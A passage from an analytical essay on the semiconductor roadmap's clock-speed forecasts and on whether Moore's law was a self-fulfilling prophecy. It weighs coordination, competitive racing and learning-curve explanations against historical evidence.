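Still, Nickel is right that the 2007 edition made an important change. It capped the power of the whole chip, which limits the clock whatever the source of the extra speed. The thermal argument of 2005 explains why designers would stop shortening pipeline stages, but not why the gain of 17 per cent a year from faster transistors would end.

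The committee could have drawn this conclusion earlier from its own numbers. In 2001 it allowed the power of a fast processor to rise from 130 watts to 288 by 2016, a factor of 2.2. Over the same period it expected five doublings of the transistor count, a 17-fold increase in clock speed and a fall in voltage from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. If capacitance per transistor shrinks in line with the half-pitch, the formula gives about 12 times as much switching power. With the 0.8 volts the committee later forecast for 2016, the increase is nearly 50-fold. This rough estimate ignores leakage and assumes that the same share of transistors switches in each cycle, but the gap between it and the allowed power is too large for that to matter much.

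Members of the design group knew about the gap. On a slide with the line "Power knob running out," Kahng wrote that the industry would need a 25-fold improvement in power management by 2016. In 2005 the ITRS calculated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages nearly fourfold by 2020.

The same 2005 chapter also describes putting several processor cores on one chip, which is what manufacturers did instead. Two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage do the same total work as one core at full speed and, by the formula, use a quarter of the power. (Designers usually could not lower the voltage that far, for the reasons above.) The committee expected the number of cores to double with each generation. Although it had identified both the problem and the industry's eventual solution, it left the clock forecast rising at 17 per cent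 a year.

Nickel asked several industry insiders whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure to predict the slowdown or merely the end of some ambitious targets. Most of those who replied explained the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question, and he declined to say how much wishful thinking had been involved. He said that prediction is difficult and that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost. That is a fair point about transistor counts, which did keep growing, but a weaker defence of the speed forecasts, because Moore's law doesn't require faster clocks and Dennard's own paper had explained why the voltage could not fall indefinitely.

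### The rejected forecast of zero growth

Defenders of the roadmap usually say its numbers were targets, and for 2007 there is direct evidence of this. Kahng, who worked on the roadmap for over 17 years, writes that product speeds were "already visibly flattening" when the design group revised its model. The group considered forecasting no growth at all, but rejected this because it feared a flat forecast would stall improvements in transistors and circuits that other kinds of chips needed.

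To fit 8 per cent clock-speed growth within the power limit, the group had to assume that the share of transistors switching in each cycle would fall by 5 per cent a year. Kahng calls this reduction "magic, design-based". In 2009 the ITRS attributed it to better design and heavier use of known low-power techniques, and called its assumptions conservative. The design factor in the committee's 2013 density forecast was a similar adjustment.

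The power ceiling was uncertain. The 2007 footnote gives 200 watts, Kahng's account of the 2007 revision gives 130, and the 2009 chapter says that processors had stabilised at about 120. The lower figures would have left even less room for a faster clock.

According to Kahng, the contributors saw the slowdown and chose a higher number for a reason. A target can also be useful even if nobody expects to meet it in full, and makers of phone and network chips did benefit from faster transistors.

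But his explanation covers only 2007, and the largest errors were in forecasts made from 2001 to 2005. He attributes the 2001 forecast to the expected improvement in transistor speed and mentions no similar decision to aim high. The committee also didn't tell its readers in 2007 that it had aimed high. In a footnote, it said the 8 per cent figure reflected recent trends and expected trade-offs, so someone planning a product or a research programme around 14.3 GHz in 2022 could not have known that the group had considered zero. The group also didn't need the clock forecast to encourage work on transistors, because the roadmap already had a separate target for transistor speed. It could have kept that target high and published an honest forecast for the clock.

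The inflated clock forecasts also affected other parts of the roadmap, because other working groups took the clock trend as a requirement for their own tables. In 2005 the ITRS acknowledged that this had led to transistors with large leakage currents and extremely thin insulation, which made the heat problem worse, at least in the roadmap's projections. According to Kahng, the lower clock forecast of 2007 allowed the device specialists to relax their own target from 17 to 13 per cent a year, which made leakage easier to control. Between 2009 and 2011 they found that even 13 per cent was incompatible with the limits on leakage. The group then settled on 4 per cent for the clock and 8 per cent for the transistors.

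## Did the roadmap make Moore's law come true?

When the roadmap's design group refused to publish a forecast of zero growth in clock speed, it assumed that the forecast could affect what engineers built. A popular account of Moore's law goes much further. It holds that the number of transistors kept doubling because chip makers and their suppliers expected it to and invested accordingly. On this view, Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the roadmap kept the companies working to the same dates.

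### How a shared date could fulfil itself

Flamm (2004) points out in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that many separate technologies have to work together in a chip factory. A lithography tool that prints finer lines is of little use until chemical firms supply a suitable light-sensitive coating and other toolmakers supply machines that can etch and inspect the result. Each supplier has to spend money years in advance and loses some of that money if it is ready long before the others.

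If the industry could manage a new node every two years or every three, the pace could depend on what suppliers expect. If they all expect three years, a supplier gains little by being ready after two, because the other suppliers' products won't be ready. If they all expect two, a supplier that takes three loses orders. Either pace can sustain itself, and a published date helps to settle which one does. A roadmap can only influence the pace in this way if both paces are technically possible and a firm can't profit by going early on its own.

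The sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested in *Knowing Machines* (1996) that a pattern of technical change persists partly because people believe it will and plan accordingly. Moore's law was one of his examples, and he complained that hardly anyone had studied what determined it.

Moore said much the same, calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in Schaller, 1996, *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*). He pointed to the trade association's roadmap, with its new generation every three years, and added that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they left the curve. The roadmap and the fear of falling behind are different mechanisms, since a firm that fears its rivals has a reason to hurry whether or not anyone publishes a roadmap. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* also gives the risk of falling behind competitors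 as the reason companies keep the law going.

Robert Schaller, who studied the roadmap at George Mason University, treats it as one contributor to Moore's law, though people often cite him as saying that the roadmap made the law come true. *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001) describes the roadmap as "one important element of a broader industrial arrangement". He argues that this arrangement grew out of technological, economic, institutional and cultural factors, and that all of it depended on the goal of keeping up the historical rate of progress. *Moore's law* (Schaller, 1997) makes a stronger claim, but about the law itself, which it calls the industry's "central driving force" and credits with setting the pace of innovation.

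The historian Christophe Lécuyer, who has written about Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, says Intel executives used the law together with the roadmap to drive innovation. This is good evidence that they took both seriously, but weaker evidence that the roadmap changed what they did, because Intel helped write it. Moore himself chaired the committee for the 1992 edition. If Intel put its own plans into the roadmap and then carried them out, those forecasts would come true without the roadmap having changed anything Intel did, though it may still have influenced suppliers.

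### A law that changed as it went along

A prediction can be self-fulfilling only if it stays the same long enough for people to act on it. Ethan Mollick, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in a 2006 history that "Moore's law" is a series of laws that replaced one another, and that in hindsight people mistake them for one accurate prediction.

Moore's 1965 version of the law was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of processing the silicon over more of them, but a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect. In any year, some number of components per chip therefore gives the lowest cost per component. Moore saw that this number was doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975.

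By 1975 Moore's explanation had become technical. He attributed a roughly 65,000-fold increase in the number of components on a chip since about 1960 to larger chips (a factor of 20), finer lines (32) and cleverness in design (the remaining 100). He expected a new type of memory, the charge-coupled device, to use up most of what cleverness could still contribute, and thought the number would double only every two years from about 1980. The new memory failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed to the rate he had predicted almost at once, years earlier than he expected. The law's reputation still survived because he had forecast the slowdown. He told Mollick in 2005 that he didn't think "anybody was planning their business around" the 1975 figure. If he remembered correctly, the industry came to double the number every two years without trying to follow his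 forecast.

Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, then made the trend look more regular than it was. In 1977 he published articles in *Science* and *Scientific American* that reused Moore's 1975 graph without adding any newer chips. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make. His graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, and he explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came near the limit. Noyce labelled the graph as circuit complexity over time, so readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth in chips generally. Mollick believes these articles established the popular idea of the law, but he admits his evidence is circumstantial.

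To measure the later trend, Mollick plotted the number of transistors per square millimetre for 43 DRAM chips from five generations, introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. A curve that doubles every 26 months accounts for 76 per cent of the variation. (He also gives the growth as 31 per cent a year, which matches 26 months only as a continuously compounded rate. The ordinary yearly increase is about 38 per cent.)

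Larger chips help explain the difference between Mollick's rate and the popular 18-month doubling time, which counts components per chip rather than density. At Mollick's rate, density grows 2.6-fold in three years. Doubling components per chip every 18 months means a fourfold increase over the same period, which would require chip area to grow about 1.5-fold. That is close to the factor of 1.6 in the 1992 roadmap.

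### The 64K memory chip

Mollick accepts that the 26-month law is a label people gave the trend afterwards. He thinks the real puzzle is why the trend stayed so steady for almost two decades, when earlier versions of the law had lasted only a few years each. He attributes this mainly to competition from Japan.

In the late 1970s the industry settled on a few standard products and manufacturing processes, which made it easier for newcomers to enter. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government brought five electronics companies together in a research programme and paid 40 per cent of the cost, about a quarter of a billion dollars. For the next generation of memory, the 64-kilobit DRAM, most US manufacturers tried to introduce techniques they would also need for the 256-kilobit chip, and ran into delays. The Japanese firms upgraded their 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two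 years ahead of them. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips quickly and at enormous cost. By 1983 Japanese firms held three quarters of the world DRAM market.

Before this, a delay at the few US firms able to make a new chip could postpone the whole generation. Now, firms that were late lost customers to competitors. The first firms to market could also build up volume and cut their prices before the others arrived. Trying to beat the usual pace was dangerous too, since that was how the US firms had fallen behind. So competition could keep firms from moving much slower or faster than a common pace, even if nobody consulted a forecast.

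All this happened about a decade before the 1992 workshop. Mollick mentions the US roadmaps only at the end of his paper, in a list of factors that later reinforced the pattern, and he doesn't estimate their effect. His case rests heavily on one generation of one product. It also better explains why firms kept pace with each other than why their common pace was 26 months in particular.

### Tuomi's objection

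Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law never described the industry accurately and did not drive it. He finds that the number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. He also doubts the 1975 confirmation of Moore's first prediction, in which Moore treated a memory chip that held 16,384 bits as having about 64,000 components.

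The objection is decisive against the 18-month version of the law. Starting from the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first processor in 1971, doubling every 18 months gives about 1.5 billion in 2000, when the Pentium 4 had 42 million. But Moore's own two-year version gives 52 million, which is only about a quarter too high after 29 years. The agreement is partly luck, because Intel moved a lot of densely packed memory onto the processor chip in the late 1990s. Growth was irregular, but it still followed a long-run trend, and something must have sustained that trend.

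Tuomi's own explanation is that new markets outside the chip industry kept appearing in time to absorb the extra chips, from calculators and minicomputers to the IBM PC and the internet. But his history also includes a good example of people acting on their belief in the trend. At Fairchild in the early 1960s, Noyce promised to sell chips for far less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall. Tuomi writes that the industry has been "falling forward" in this way ever since, and that the belief has often proved justified. Low prices led to more uses for chips, and the larger volume helped to justify the prices. This is very close to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it worked through pricing and began some 30 years before the first roadmap.

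### Coordination, racing or description

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" covers at least two causes, coordination and racing. With coordination, suppliers are ready at the same time because they share a schedule. With racing, each firm hurries because a faster rival would take its customers. That pressure can be strong. By Flamm's figures, each node halves the area of a component while the cost of processing a square centimetre of good silicon stays roughly constant, so a firm one node behind pays about twice as much for the silicon in each component.

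It is also possible that Moore's law is a mere description, and that the pace comes from something that doesn't depend on anyone's belief in it. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents one such theory, from Wally Rhines, a former head of the design-software firm Mentor Graphics. He attributes the steady pace to a learning curve, the tendency of manufacturers to become more efficient as they gain experience. In its usual form, the cost of a unit is proportional to

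*N*^(−*b*)

where *N* is the total number of units made so far and *b* is a constant. If *N* grows by a steady percentage each year, cost falls by a steady percentage each year. The result looks like a law about time, although time has no direct effect on it.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations:

| | Coordination | Racing | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
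| Without a roadmap | Slower or more uneven progress | Much the same pace | The same pace |
| A firm could be ready before the published date | It gains little by going early | It goes early | The date is irrelevant |
| Sales slump for several years | The schedule can hold for a while | The strongest firms keep going | Progress slows |

### What the record supports

Some evidence suggests that the roadmap helped the industry coordinate. Suppliers of equipment and materials provided 185 of the 839 contributors to the 2001 edition, so many of the people who had to meet the roadmap's dates helped to set them. The ITRS stated that year that the roadmap had improved decisions about research investment "at all levels", but it offered no measurements. Researchers and funding bodies also cited the ITRS to explain why a project was needed, which shows that its tables shaped how people justified their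 work, but not which projects would have gone ahead anyway.

Components per chip had already been growing exponentially for three decades when the 1992 group met, and its members projected that trend forward. The roadmap can therefore at most have sustained Moore's law after that.

The industry did not follow the roadmap's version of Moore's law. Memory capacity grew more slowly than the 1994 committee had assumed, while new nodes arrived every two years instead of every three. If the roadmap's dates had determined when suppliers were ready, the tools for a two-year cycle should not have existed yet.

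In 2001, the ITRS explained that companies often used its main figures as targets to reach "ahead of schedule to achieve industry leadership". This is probably the best evidence that firms paid attention to the roadmap, but firms that try to beat a forecast tend to make it wrong.

The roadmap could have sped up progress by giving every firm a target date to beat, but Flamm's price data can't isolate its effect. DRAM prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 12 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 64 per cent a year from 1995 to 1998. The faster fall fits this explanation, but prices also depend on how much capacity firms have built and how many computers people are buying. Flamm describes the years around 1985 to 1995 as exceptional, with trade disputes, active government policy and then a burst of demand for PCs.

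Two failures show that agreeing on a date didn't guarantee progress. The roadmap's clock-speed figures didn't produce faster clocks, because agreement between companies couldn't solve the problem of heat. The failure of the 450-millimetre wafer is stronger evidence, because changing the wafer size is almost purely a problem of coordination. Toolmakers have to redesign their machines together, and no single firm can switch alone. The roadmap gave a date for the change, but the industry still stopped work on it, so a published date evidently wasn't enough to make the companies commit the money.

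The growth in research needed to keep up the pace suggests that the trend did not simply run by itself. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and someone had to keep deciding to pay for them. Firms may have done so because they were determined to hit a target, or because a growing market let them afford more research. The ITRS put average market growth at about 17 per cent a year, which multiplies sales by 18 in about 18 years, though rising wages would absorb part of that. The research effort had also been growing for two decades before the first roadmap.

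On this evidence, racing explains more than coordination through the roadmap does. The roadmap may still have helped by reducing how often chip makers had to wait for a missing tool or material, but nobody seems to have measured this.

A long slump in sales could provide better evidence by separating the learning curve from the other two explanations, because experience builds up more slowly when factories produce less. The end of the ITRS is a poor natural experiment because IEEE had started the successor before the last edition came out, and density had been falling short since about 2008. Toolmakers' development records would be more useful. If a toolmaker brought a delivery date forward after a new edition moved a node, and no customer had asked for it, the roadmap changed an investment. If the customers' requests came first, the committee was only writing down what the firms had already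 decided.
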